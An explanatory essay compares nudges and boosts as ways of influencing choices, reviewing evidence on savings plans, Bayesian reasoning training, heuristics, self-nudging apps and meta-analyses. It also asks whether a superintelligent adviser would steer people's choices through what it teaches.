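# Boosting or nudging as a superintelligence's way of influencing human choices

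## What are nudges and boosts, and why would a superintelligence have to choose between them?

A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that their behaviour shifts predictably, while leaving every option open and incentives much the same. A boost builds people's competence to make their own choices. Both belong to behavioural public policy, which uses research on decision-making to influence behaviour without bans or taxes. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudging famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff later set out boosting as a separate approach.

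Thaler and Sunstein call the setting of a choice its choice architecture. It includes the default (what happens if a person does nothing), the order of the options and their wording. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level, but not when it bans junk food, which removes an option, or doubles the price of cake. People must also be able to avoid a nudge easily and cheaply. Sunstein calls nudges that inform people, such as labels, warnings and reminders, educative nudges. They overlap a good deal with short-term boosts, which improve a decision in one context, for instance by showing a patient risk figures in a clear format. The contrast is sharper between a nudge like a default, which teaches nothing, and what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call a long-term boost, which gives a person a lasting skill to use at will in new situations.

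A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Even without formal power, it would probably influence many human choices, because people would ask it for advice. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thinking, treats AI advisers as the next step from tools like GPS and points to systems that already help doctors diagnose patients. It argues that if superintelligent advisers on morality become possible, we should also expect superintelligent advisers on prudence, which means running one's own life well. Saving for old age is a standard problem of prudence, and both the best-known nudge and a proposed rival boost are meant to address it.

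### Two ways to get people to save

Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Save More Tomorrow*, started with people who want to save more but don't get round to it. They cite a survey of employees with 401(k) accounts, the usual American workplace pension, in which two-thirds thought they saved too little. About a third of those who thought so planned to save more within a few months, but four months later 86 per cent of the planners had changed nothing.

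Under their plan, Save More Tomorrow, the employer approaches employees well before a scheduled pay rise and invites them to commit now to saving more later. The higher contribution starts with the first pay packet after the rise and goes up with each further rise until it reaches a preset maximum. Employees can leave the plan at any time.

The plan uses some familiar weaknesses without trying to cure them. Present bias, the extra weight people give to consumption now or very soon, fades when the sacrifice is some way off, so employees are asked to commit next year's money. People also feel a loss about twice as keenly as an equal gain, so the contributions come out of a pay rise and employees don't see their pay packet shrink. Inertia also increases saving, because an employee who has joined and then does nothing saves more every year.

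A midsize manufacturing company was the first to try the plan, in 1998. An investment consultant met 286 employees and recommended a savings rate to each, but only 79 took the advice. He offered the plan to the other 207, and 162 joined. Four-fifths of the joiners stayed in through three pay rises, and the joiners' average savings rate rose from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of pay over 28 months. The employees who had taken the consultant's advice ended up at 8.7 per cent. Employees were not randomly assigned to the plan, so the joiners may have been readier to save anyway. The company also had its own reason to want them to save more, because under American rules, low saving among its lower-paid workers was limiting what its executives could put into their own accounts.

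Many employers have since made rising contributions the default, and the results look much weaker. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared employees hired in the year before and the year after their firms introduced such policies. Default escalation added 0.2 per cent of income to long-run saving. Across 21 pension plans, only 43 per cent of employees escalated their contributions on the first date. People without the default raised their contributions over time anyway, and people who changed jobs cashed out much of what they had saved. The 0.2 figure comes from two companies, and it rises to 0.9 assuming the higher acceptance rates seen at the fund manager Vanguard. It is also weak evidence about the original plan, Save More Tomorrow, which people chose to join. The two versions are easy to confuse. For example, *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig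 and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) describes Save More Tomorrow itself as a plan that binds people unless they opt out.

By 2017 nobody had proposed a standard boost for the same problem, so Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketched their own from two techniques that had shown promise separately.

The first is teaching rules of thumb. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar trained small business owners in the Dominican Republic to keep business and household money in two separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with an IOU. At the end of the month, the owner counts the money in the business drawer to find the profit. This training improved owners' financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. A savings version would leave out compound interest and inflation and teach something like the 1/N rule, splitting one's money equally among the N funds on offer.

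The second technique strengthens a person's sense of connection with their future self. Someone who thinks of their future self as a stranger has little reason to save for retirement. Hershfield and colleagues showed people digitally aged pictures of themselves, and those who interacted with the pictures were more willing to wait for a later reward. The boost would be the ability to summon that sense of connection oneself when a small pleasure now could lead to a large loss later.

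Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff regard it as an empirical question whether their boost would raise savings more than the nudge. They care about the difference in who decides what to do. A woman who has learned both skills might conclude that she already saves plenty, or that her debts come first. A member of Save More Tomorrow can reach either conclusion and leave, but the plan relies on most members not bothering to.

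The distinction between nudges and boosts is less clear than the two terms suggest. UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school publication, calls the exercise of connecting with one's future self a "mental time travel nudge". That label seems fair when a bank shows customers an aged photograph of themselves once, at the moment of choice. The exercise becomes a boost only if customers can later connect with their future selves unprompted.

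### Two readings of bounded rationality

Nudging and boosting start from different views of how well people decide, but both views go back to Herbert Simon. He used the term bounded rationality for the fact that people with limited time, knowledge and computing power settle for approximations instead of working out the best choice. He also stressed that a limited mind can do well when its methods fit its environment. Roughly speaking, one research programme went on to study the mind's limits, while another studied the fit between its methods and its environment.

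Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the first tradition, known as heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a simple rule for deciding that ignores part of the information. Kahneman and Tversky granted that heuristics usually work, but showed that they also produce systematic errors. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives a typical finding: patients are far more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90 per cent are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 per cent are dead. Doctors are swayed by the wording too. If even experts make such errors, training seems unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to change the setting in which people choose. This approach also depends on the errors being systematic, because a choice architect can only exploit mistakes that people make predictably.

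The second programme, the study of simple heuristics, is most closely associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Its main result is that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate. A complicated model that learns from a small sample tends to fit the random quirks of that sample and then predict badly, while a crude rule is less prone to this error. On this view, a good decision-maker has a set of such rules and knows when to use each one. People can learn this skill, so it is worth teaching.

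Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiments were designed. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, point out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s usually gave people practice and feedback, and concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. Heuristics-and-biases researchers mostly used written puzzles that offered little chance to learn. The results can both be right, since a person may get a puzzle wrong at first and still do well by the twentieth round. But that doesn't explain why some experts err after years of practice. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) examined how well each policy follows from its own theory, and found gaps in both, with worse ones for nudging. They advocate boosting themselves, so I would not rely heavily on that ranking.

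### Why somebody has to arrange the choice

Thaler and Sunstein argue that nobody can give up choice architecture, even someone persuaded by Gigerenzer who would rather simply teach. In the 2003 paper they imagine the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. The last option sounds neutral but may not be possible, because customers whose choices depend on the order may have no settled preference for her to copy.

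Pensions raise the same difficulty. An employer has to decide what happens to employees who say nothing. At one company, enrolling them by default instead of leaving them out raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent. Sunstein and Thaler argue that requiring everyone to choose would also affect enrolment, and would override people who would rather not choose. They call objecting to all such influence "a literal nonstarter".

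Critics of this argument accept that surroundings always influence people, but they see a moral difference between a setting that happens to do so and one that somebody designed to do so, because only the designed setting makes one person's choice depend on another person's will. The director could decide that her customers' diets are not her concern.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that whether a choice architect can avoid controlling people's choices depends on what the architect knows. They compare two cafeteria managers who can both change the layout of the room. Carolyn can reliably predict what customers will eat under every layout, including the one she inherited and a random one. Naïve Bill has had a week of training and understands the effect of only one layout. He gains control over what people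 eat only if he uses that layout, so a customer can fairly complain that he should have left things alone. Carolyn can't avoid control this way, because even if she changes nothing, she does so knowing what people will eat. Ivanković and Moles conclude that in her case it makes little moral difference whether she changes the room or leaves it as it is.

Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument: because choice architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they are contributing to. Neither argument shows that any particular layout is good. Ivanković and Moles say explicitly that theirs is neutral about which choices the architect should steer people toward.

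Their argument also assumes that the architect knows how a design will affect people's choices. Human architects seldom do, and most people who design pension plans are closer to Bill than to Carolyn. For example, earlier research had found that about 85 per cent of people accepted default escalation, in which their pension contributions rise automatically, but Choi and colleagues put the figure at 43 per cent.

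A superintelligence could nearly always be in the position of Carolyn, the school cafeteria director in *Nudge* who knows how the arrangement of the food affects what students choose. If it can forecast what a person will do after each answer it might give, in each order and wording, then declining to answer and answering at random are also options with known results, and it can't excuse itself by saying it merely left things as they were. It could refuse to make the forecast, but an adviser that could easily find out what its words will do, and prefers not to, has a weak claim to innocence. The argument weakens wherever the forecasts fail, and how predictable individual people are is an open question.

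### From the menu to the curriculum

A superintelligence that only ever boosted people's skills would seem to leave their choices to them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that choice architecture is inevitable, but they draw a different lesson from it. Because no public policymaker controls every setting in which people choose, it makes sense to give people skills they can use in settings that nobody benevolent has designed. A boost aims to build competence and, as Herzog and Hertwig describe it, lets the person decide whether and how far to use it. It also needs the person's attention and cooperation, so it can't work unnoticed as a default can.

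A superintelligence could shape a choice without governing it. Teachers, friends and supermarket shelves all shape choices, and it is hard to imagine a life without such influence. From here on, governing a choice means picking an influence for the choice it will produce, when the people affected cannot effectively contest that influence.

Carolyn meets only the first half of that definition. In Ivanković and Moles's story, an annoyed customer recognises her layout from a magazine article and organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. Her replacements then put up almost the same layout by accident. It influences customers as much as before, but nobody chose it for that purpose, so nobody is governing anyone. *Self++* (2026), a proposed framework for AI assistance in extended reality, similarly allows an AI to act as a choice architect provided that users can always recognise, contest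 and revise how it is shaping their choices.

The main worry with a superintelligence is whether people could contest its influence. To contest Carolyn's layout, a customer had to notice it and have some idea of how else the food could be arranged. Someone learning from a vastly better-informed teacher may be unable to do either, because much of what they would use to judge the lessons comes from the lessons themselves.

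A boost has a designer too, who decides which skills to teach, in what order, with which examples and when. In the savings boost, the aged photograph could show a frail woman of 85 or a cheerful one of 66. The 1/N rule takes the list of N funds as given. A course that begins with pensions may produce different savers from one that begins with debt. A human teacher makes these decisions with only a vague idea of where each pupil will end up. A superintelligent teacher might know what a pupil would go on to choose after each course it could offer, even though she would choose competently and with nobody pushing her. Does boosting then avoid governing her, because the choice is still hers, or does the designer now steer her through the curriculum instead of the menu of options?

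## How does a boost work, and how can it be told from a nudge?

Whether a teacher steers her pupils depends partly on what her lessons leave them able to do. Medical statistics are a well-studied example. Herzog and Hertwig describe a doctor in an outpatient clinic who sees a man with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. In the past year, 10 per cent of the clinic's walk-in patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These symptoms occur in 80 per cent of patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of patients without it. How likely is it that the man has sepsis?

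The doctor needs to know the chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis. The 80 per cent figure is instead the chance that a patient with sepsis has the symptoms. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) lists confusing the two among the typical errors. It cites research in which doctors and HIV counsellors took a positive test as proof of infection when the real chance was about 70 per cent.

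The boost replaces the percentages with counts of people. The doctor imagines 100 patients, 10 with sepsis and 90 without. Of the 10, 8 have the symptoms and 2 don't. Of the 90, 9 have the symptoms and 81 don't. In total, 17 patients have the symptoms and 8 of them have sepsis, so the man's chance of having sepsis is 8/17, or about 47 per cent. The doctor can draw these splits as a small tree.

Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. If P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, then:

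P(sepsis | symptoms) = P(sepsis) × P(symptoms | sepsis) ÷ [P(sepsis) × P(symptoms | sepsis) + P(no sepsis) × P(symptoms | no sepsis)]

= (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Psychologists call the counts in the tree natural frequencies. These counts make the calculation easier because the 8 and the 9 come from the same 100 patients, so they already reflect how rare sepsis is. The original 80 and 10 per cent describe two groups of very different sizes, so the doctor has to adjust for that before comparing them. Writing "80 out of 100" instead of 80 per cent wouldn't help, because it still leaves out the size of the group.

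According to a meta-analysis that Steib and colleagues cite, people without training solve about 5 per cent of such problems when they get probabilities and about 25 per cent when they get natural frequencies. Changing the format helps a lot, but most answers are still wrong.

### From a clear format to a lasting skill

A hospital that prints the finished tree beside a test result gives the patient a short-term boost. She understands this result, but she needs someone else to draw the tree for the next one.

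That dependence can matter a great deal. In 1995 a British committee on drug safety announced that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis. Many women gave up the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Both descriptions are accurate, so whoever chose between them had a lot of influence over what women did.

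A long-term boost teaches people to do the conversion themselves. A woman with this skill in 1995 still couldn't have turned "doubled" into a number of patients without knowing the starting risk, but she would have known to ask for it.

The best-known evidence that people can keep such a skill comes from Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), who used a computer tutorial of less than two hours to teach people to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. Fifteen weeks later, the trainees did as well as they had right after it. In Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, 113 students learned either Bayes's rule or one of three methods based on tables or frequencies. All the groups did equally well at first, but after four weeks the students who had learned Bayes's rule solved fewer problems than the others.

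A larger and more recent experiment found that the skill fades. Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four courses, lasting about half an hour, or to no course. The most successful course taught the double tree, a diagram that splits patients once by illness and once by test result, so the total with a positive result has its own box. For a student with average school mathematics, the estimated share of correct answers rose from 15 per cent before this course to 72 per cent just after it, then fell to 57 per cent eight weeks later. With natural frequencies and no diagram, the share rose to 56 per cent and then fell to 34. Students who took no course also improved, ending at about 25 per cent, presumably because they had practised on the tests.

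The students' notes help to explain the decline. Straight after the course, 79 per cent of the double-tree group drew the diagram with its counts, but eight weeks later only half did. Remembering a diagram wasn't enough to prevent a decline, though. Another group learned the tree that schools normally use, which shows probabilities instead of counts. At the follow-up, 78 per cent of them could still draw it, but their estimated score had dropped from 58 to 38 per cent.

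The courses were shorter than Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's, which may partly explain the different result. Either way, how much people retain from a boost can depend heavily on the lesson's design. Two months after two courses that taught the same calculation with the same worked example, students' results differed by 23 percentage points.

### A rule simple enough to check

People often don't know the relevant probabilities or don't have time to work with them. A boost can then teach a heuristic. *Simple rules for detecting depression* (Jenny, Pachur and colleagues, 2013) builds one from four yes-or-no questions. They ask whether a person has cried more than usual in the past week, whether she has been disappointed in herself or hated herself, whether she is discouraged about the future, and whether she feels like a failure. The first "no" ends the questioning, and the rule classes her as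 not depressed. If she answers "yes" to all four, the rule classes her as having clinically depressed mood, and she should see a specialist for a diagnosis.

They built the rule on the answers of 1,382 young women and tested it on answers collected about 18 months later, mostly from the same women. It used 1.2 questions on average and classified 98.6 per cent of the women correctly. A logistic regression, a statistical model that weighed five answers together, classified 97.6 per cent correctly.

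Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Only 26 of the 1,392 women in the second round had depressed mood, so a rule that called everybody healthy would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. The four questions identified 46 per cent of the depressed women, the regression identified 57 per cent, and counting the "yes" answers to five questions identified 75 per cent. Depressed mood was also measured by a 21-item questionnaire that already contained the four questions, not by a clinician.

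The rule's advantage is transparency. A nurse can memorize it, see which answer led to the result, and notice where it goes wrong. For example, the most severe answer to the questionnaire's item on crying is that the person wants to cry but no longer can. Someone in that state might truthfully answer "no" to the first question, and the rule would classify her as healthy. A nurse who knows the rule can spot this gap and keep asking. It would be much harder to spot in a table of regression weights.

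But she can follow every step of a rule without knowing why somebody arranged it that way. Jenny and colleagues chose a layout that suits a population in which depression is rare. It raises few false alarms but misses many cases. They also tried a reversed version, which told depressed and healthy women apart about as well but raised the alarm more readily. Herzog and Hertwig describe a similar tree for spotting failing banks, which also raises the alarm readily. It flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis, but also half of those that survived. Whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm is a value judgement, and a user can learn the rule perfectly without finding out that somebody has made that judgement for her.

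It also matters who can see the rule. Jenny and colleagues count it as an advantage that a clinician can apply such a tree "even unnoticeably". The patient then answers the questions without seeing the rule the doctor is following.

### People who nudge themselves

Some boosts teach self-nudging, which means arranging one's own choice architecture to serve one's own goals. Someone who has learned why supermarkets put chocolate next to the till can keep her own chocolate in a high cupboard. The press release *Boosting decision-making skills*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes this as a way to combine boosting and nudging. That seems right, because the high cupboard is an ordinary nudge, but she needs skill to know that it will make her less likely to eat the chocolate and to decide to use it.

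A phone app called one sec works on the same principle. The user picks the apps she wants to open less often. Whenever she taps one of them, one sec makes her wait a few seconds and then asks whether she really wants to open it. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks users opened the chosen apps 57 per cent less and were more satisfied with their use of social media. TIME reports that the study had 280 participants and gives two causes for the drop. Users gave up on some attempts during the pause, and after six weeks they also tried to open the apps less often. The second effect suggests that a habit was weakening, though people might also stop tapping an app because the wait annoys them.

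Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), including one sec's developer, Frederik Riedel, analysed data from 1,039 users of the app. Many took breaks from it, came back with a pattern of overuse, and recovered quickly once the pauses resumed. That suggests their restraint still depended in good part on the pauses. There is similar evidence on Wellspent, an app that interrupts people when they reach a time limit they have set. In a randomised trial reported in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, users spent less time on their most problematic apps but showed no significant gain in self-efficacy, roughly their confidence that they could manage by themselves. A successful boost might be expected to raise that confidence as well as competence.

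A self-nudge is a person's own only to the extent that she made the decisions behind it. If an AI adviser picks the apps, sets the delay and writes the message, and the user taps "accept", she has agreed to a nudge without learning much about designing one.

### Seven differences and one test

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges such as defaults with long-term boosts on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Nudge | Long-term boost |
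|---|---|---|
| Immediate target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research behind it | Studies of systematic error | Studies of what people do well and can learn |
| Route to behaviour | Uses biases and inertia, together with a changed setting | Changes skills, knowledge, tools or the setting |
| View of the mind | A fast, intuitive system makes errors that a slow, deliberate one often fails to correct | Training can change how people think and motivate themselves |
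| After removal | Behaviour reverts | Effects persist |
| Ambition | Repair one mistake in one context | Equip people for one domain or many |
| Moral implications | May bypass autonomy and transparency | Needs openness and cooperation, which people can refuse |

The dimensions overlap, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge, and several describe the designer more than the intervention. A designer can teach a useful skill or set a default whether she thinks intuition is hopelessly error-prone or has great faith in human competence. The person being influenced usually can't check what the designer believed or intended. The last row might help him if boosts really are always transparent. Otherwise his best test is the row on removal, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer as an empirical way to distinguish boosts from nudges.

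Their reversibility test is to remove an intervention that works, keep everything else the same, and see what people do. The intervention was probably a nudge if people return to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour persists. For example, if a canteen moves its fruit from a prominent spot back to a dark corner and customers return to cake, the prominent placement was probably a nudge. If a doctor still reads test results correctly a year after a course on natural frequencies, the course was more likely a boost. The test identifies which of the two an intervention was, whereas trials that compare boosts with nudges measure which works better.

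It isn't always obvious which intervention to remove. If a woman deletes the app one sec and her scrolling returns, the app was a nudge. But suppose she installed it after a class on self-nudging. If she can still set up the app again or find another trick long after the class ended, the class looks like a boost. Both verdicts seem correct, because the app and the class are different interventions.

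The test also assumes that people keep a competence once they have it, and that they still want what it helps them get. Steib and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the first assumption, because some of the improvement in students' scores disappeared within eight weeks, although nobody had nudged them. The second assumption fails whenever people change their minds. A man who learned to budget may decide at 60 to spend more and save less, returning to his old behaviour with his skill intact. So a return to old behaviour is only weak evidence of a nudge.

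### Why lasting behaviour doesn't prove competence

A lasting effect is not much more reliable as evidence of a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a repeated nudge may leave people with a routine that outlasts it, in which case they say the nudge has turned into a boost.

This seems too generous. By their own definition, a boost gives people a competence that they can use as they choose. A customer who reaches for the fruit out of habit, after a year of going to the same shelf every day, has gained no new competence. Some habits are boosts, though. Herzog and Hertwig include the Dutch Reach, in which drivers open the car door with the hand further from it, so that they turn and see any cyclist coming up behind. A small reminder on the door handle helps until the movement becomes automatic. This is a boost because the driver knows what the movement is for and practises it for that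 reason. The reversibility test can't distinguish the two habits, because people carry on in both cases.

Inertia can also make behaviour persist after a nudge is removed, even if no habit has formed. Suppose an employer enrols all new staff in a pension by default, which is about as pure a nudge as there is, and later drops the policy. Those already enrolled will probably go on paying in, because leaving takes effort.

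Indoctrination is the most worrying case. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may keep its rules for decades after leaving, even with nobody watching. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite the psychologist Herbert Kelman's distinction between compliance, which roughly means going along with an influence for rewards or approval, and internalisation, which means adopting a behaviour because it fits one's own values. They warn that this distinction doesn't correspond exactly to the one between nudges and boosts, and the sect illustrates one reason. If its teachers also formed the values that its rules now fit, a member can feel that the rules are her own and follow them all her life without ever gaining the ability to assess them.

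A better check is to give people a problem that their teacher didn't prepare them for. Steib and colleagues did a simple version of this by giving law students a medical problem and medical students a legal one. The students did about as well on these as on problems from their own field. A harder version would use a case where the skill can support a conclusion the teacher doesn't want. If a hospital that promotes cancer screening teaches its patients to draw frequency trees, some of them should be able to use a tree to argue for skipping a scan. A patient who can only reach the hospital's conclusion has probably learned the conclusion rather than the skill. Even this check only covers skills that somebody has thought to teach or test.

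The reversibility test is also hard to apply to a superintelligence, whose influence might never stop. When a course on pensions ends, researchers can see what people do without it. They can't do this with an adviser that people consult every day, because a good decision might come from a skill the person has gained or from help she is still getting, and her behaviour looks the same either way.

Researchers could try to end the adviser's influence by asking a random group of people to go without it for six months, much as one sec's users chose to take breaks. They would learn something about dependence. But the group's friends, employers and newspapers would still consult the adviser, so it would influence the group second-hand, and the test's condition that everything else stays the same would fail. People who had grown up with the adviser would also have no earlier behaviour to go back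 to, so the test would have no baseline for them.

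## When do boosts work better than nudges, and when worse?

Ordinary human interventions, such as posters and courses, come to an end, so researchers can measure what people do during and after them. They have tested nudges far more often than boosts. Defaults work well for decisions that people make once, while most other nudges do much less than their early supporters believed. A few boosts have had lasting effects, but hardly any studies have tested a boost and a nudge on the same problem.

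### The shrinking nudge

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and estimated the average effect of a nudge at d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.43, the average nudged person scores higher than about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that most studies of nudging have reported a positive effect.

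That is less reassuring than it sounds, because journals are more likely to publish positive results, and many studies in which a nudge failed may never have been published. With few participants, only a big effect passes the usual test of statistical significance, so if small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, some failures probably went unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of this bias and gives most weight to the models that predict the data best.

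| Kind of nudge | Average effect (d) before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work, which slightly overstates their results. For all nudges together, the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, and the most precise results favour an effect by about three to one, which is weak evidence. Effects also varied widely in every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless.

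Advocates of boosting should worry about the row on information too. Labels and disclosures are the nudges most like short-term boosts, and for them the data favoured "no average effect" by 34 to 1, or by about 11 to 1 on the most precise results. Giving people facts alone seems to change little. Defenders of boosts can answer that the format matters and counts of patients help people where percentages don't, but the evidence for this is mostly about whether people understand a risk, which doesn't always change what they do.

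Government trials offer a way to avoid publication bias. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected every trial, published or not, that two of the largest American nudge units had run. It compared these 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with a separate sample of nudge trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what the designers wanted, by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the gap, and that differences in the nudges chosen explain most of the rest. The journal average is also fragile. Data Colada found that removing one paper, on labels for bananas, lowers it to 6.4 points.

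An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but can still be worth having. If rewording a letter to a million people had that effect, another 14,000 of them would act, at almost no extra cost.

More recent work hasn't settled the average effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, describes a synthesis by Hu and colleagues (2025) of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The pooled effect was 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29 and another gave 0.004, though Hu and colleagues warn that the second can overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (2025) covers boosting as well as nudging. According to the abstract in New Economics Papers' *nep-nud* (2025), the average effect across all interventions is 0.063 after correction. So it would be a mistake to compare corrected figures for nudges with uncorrected figures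 for boosts.

### Why defaults hold up

Defaults are the main exception. Even Herzog and Hertwig, who prefer boosts, accept that the research on defaults shows no sign of publication bias. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts the average effect of defaults at d = 0.58, although this estimate is based on 14 observations and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00. The nudge units' 1.4-point result doesn't count against defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their comparison.

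A default suits a decision that people make once and then leave alone. Enrolling in a pension is like this, which helps explain why automatic enrolment raises membership so much. But having enough money at 70 also depends on what people do each time they change jobs or run short of cash, and Choi and colleagues found only small long-run gains from automatic escalation of contributions.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* generalises this, predicting that nudges should work best where a single choice is enough, and that boosts should have more to offer where people must repeat a behaviour, as with exercise or taking medicine. Hu and colleagues' results loosely fit this prediction, with clearer effects for food and environmental choices than for health. But the differences between domains weren't statistically reliable, and nobody has tested the prediction by sorting the trials into single choices and repeated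 behaviours.

Repeated nudges can also have effects that last after the nudges stop. Home energy reports tell households how much energy they use, and when the reports stop, their effect shrinks by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. Presumably some households have formed habits or bought better light bulbs.

### What boosts have achieved

The two-drawer training that Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) gave to small business owners is still among the best evidence for a boost. Their randomised trial, run with a bank, compared the training with a standard accounting course. Owners who learned the rules of thumb kept their business and household money apart, made fewer errors in reporting their results and took in more revenue. The advantage over the standard course was clearest among owners who started with weaker skills.

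Ordinary financial education has a much poorer record. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014) pooled 201 studies and found that attempts to improve financial literacy explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in financial behaviour. Even courses with many hours of teaching had a negligible effect after 20 months. Herzog and Hertwig cite a more favourable meta-analysis from 2022, so the evidence against financial education isn't conclusive.

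One likely reason for the contrast is that an owner who learns the two-drawer rule knows exactly what to do tonight with the money in her till. If she is taught about compound interest, she has to remember the lesson until she next takes out a loan, and then recognise that it applies. If that is right, a good boost needs to build competence that people can use soon and in situations they will easily recognise.

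A trial with patients taking strong opioids for chronic pain suggests that how people are taught also matters. Some patients read a fact box, a table of benefits and harms. Others worked through a simulation in which they experienced the risks case by case. Both formats improved patients' understanding of the risks, but nine months later, more of the simulation group had cut down or quit opioids, and more had taken up other therapies. Whoever chose between these two boosts therefore had some influence over how many patients stayed on opioids.

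Results like these are scarce. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that many studies show only that people can learn a skill under controlled conditions. A doctor who masters a decision tree in a seminar may never use it on the ward. Designers can try to prevent this by having her plan when she will use the tree, but a nudge avoids the problem because it is present when the choice is made.

### Boosts and nudges on the same problem

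van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021), in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, compared a boost and a nudge in three wards of a Dutch hospital. One ward got posters and flyers with the slogan "in good hands", which recast hand washing as a moment of care for the patient. That was the nudge. The boost was a set of posters and flyers giving infection risks as counts, for instance that one patient in 20 catches an infection in hospital. The third ward got nothing. An observer then recorded how often nurses cleaned their hands when they should have. The rates below follow from the published estimates.

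| Ward | First check | Second check | Posters up | A week later, posters gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

The nudge had the larger immediate effect and then faded, while the boost held steady, as the theory of boosting predicts. But the figure for the ward without posters swung by 17 points for no known reason, and the last column rests on 67 observations across all three wards. Neither intervention had a statistically significant effect relative to the ward without posters once the posters were gone. The observer could also see which posters were on the wall.

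Calling the second poster a boost is also questionable, because a nurse who reads that one patient in 20 gets infected has learned a fact but not clearly a new skill. Van Roekel and colleagues admit that the distinction between boosts and nudges became tenuous in practice, and they may really have compared an emotional poster with an informative one.

They also cite Bradt (2019), a survey experiment on demand for flood insurance in which the boost was less effective than the nudge. Because it was a survey, it can't show whether anyone bought or kept a policy later. Measuring demand also favoured the nudge. Someone who learns to work out flood risks properly and decides that the insurance is a bad deal for her would count as a failure in a study of demand, even though the boost had succeeded.

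The same problem affects any trial that scores a boost by whether people do what the designer hoped. Herzog and Hertwig recommend measuring competence as well as behaviour, which would at least separate people who learned nothing from those who learned and then disagreed. They also want longer follow-ups. The hospital study and Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff's (2023) trial on household energy use are the only studies they name that compare a boost with a nudge and also look at what happened later.

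Combining the approaches may work better than using either alone. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) asked people to order from an imaginary food delivery service. The most effective intervention was to ask people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then set the greenest order as the default. Researchers call this a "nudge plus" because it adds a moment of reflection to an ordinary nudge. The study measured what people intended to order, so it provides little evidence about what they would actually eat or whether the effect would last a month.

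### Hertwig's conditions

Policymakers can't yet choose between the two approaches from trial results, so they need some other guide. Hertwig proposed one in 2017, and Herzog and Hertwig restate it. Boosting probably won't work unless people are able to learn the skill and motivated to learn and use it.

Nudging becomes questionable if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Are people's goals uncertain?
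- Do goals differ widely, or conflict within one person?
- Does the nudge have to be hidden to work?
- Might the choice architect, public or private, not be benevolent?
- Can companies build harmful choice architectures of their own?
- Is the aim to produce lasting behaviour that carries over to new situations?

In *Boosting good decisions*, Hertwig gives relentless and misleading marketing as an example of a harmful environment. Skills that people carry with them have an advantage there.

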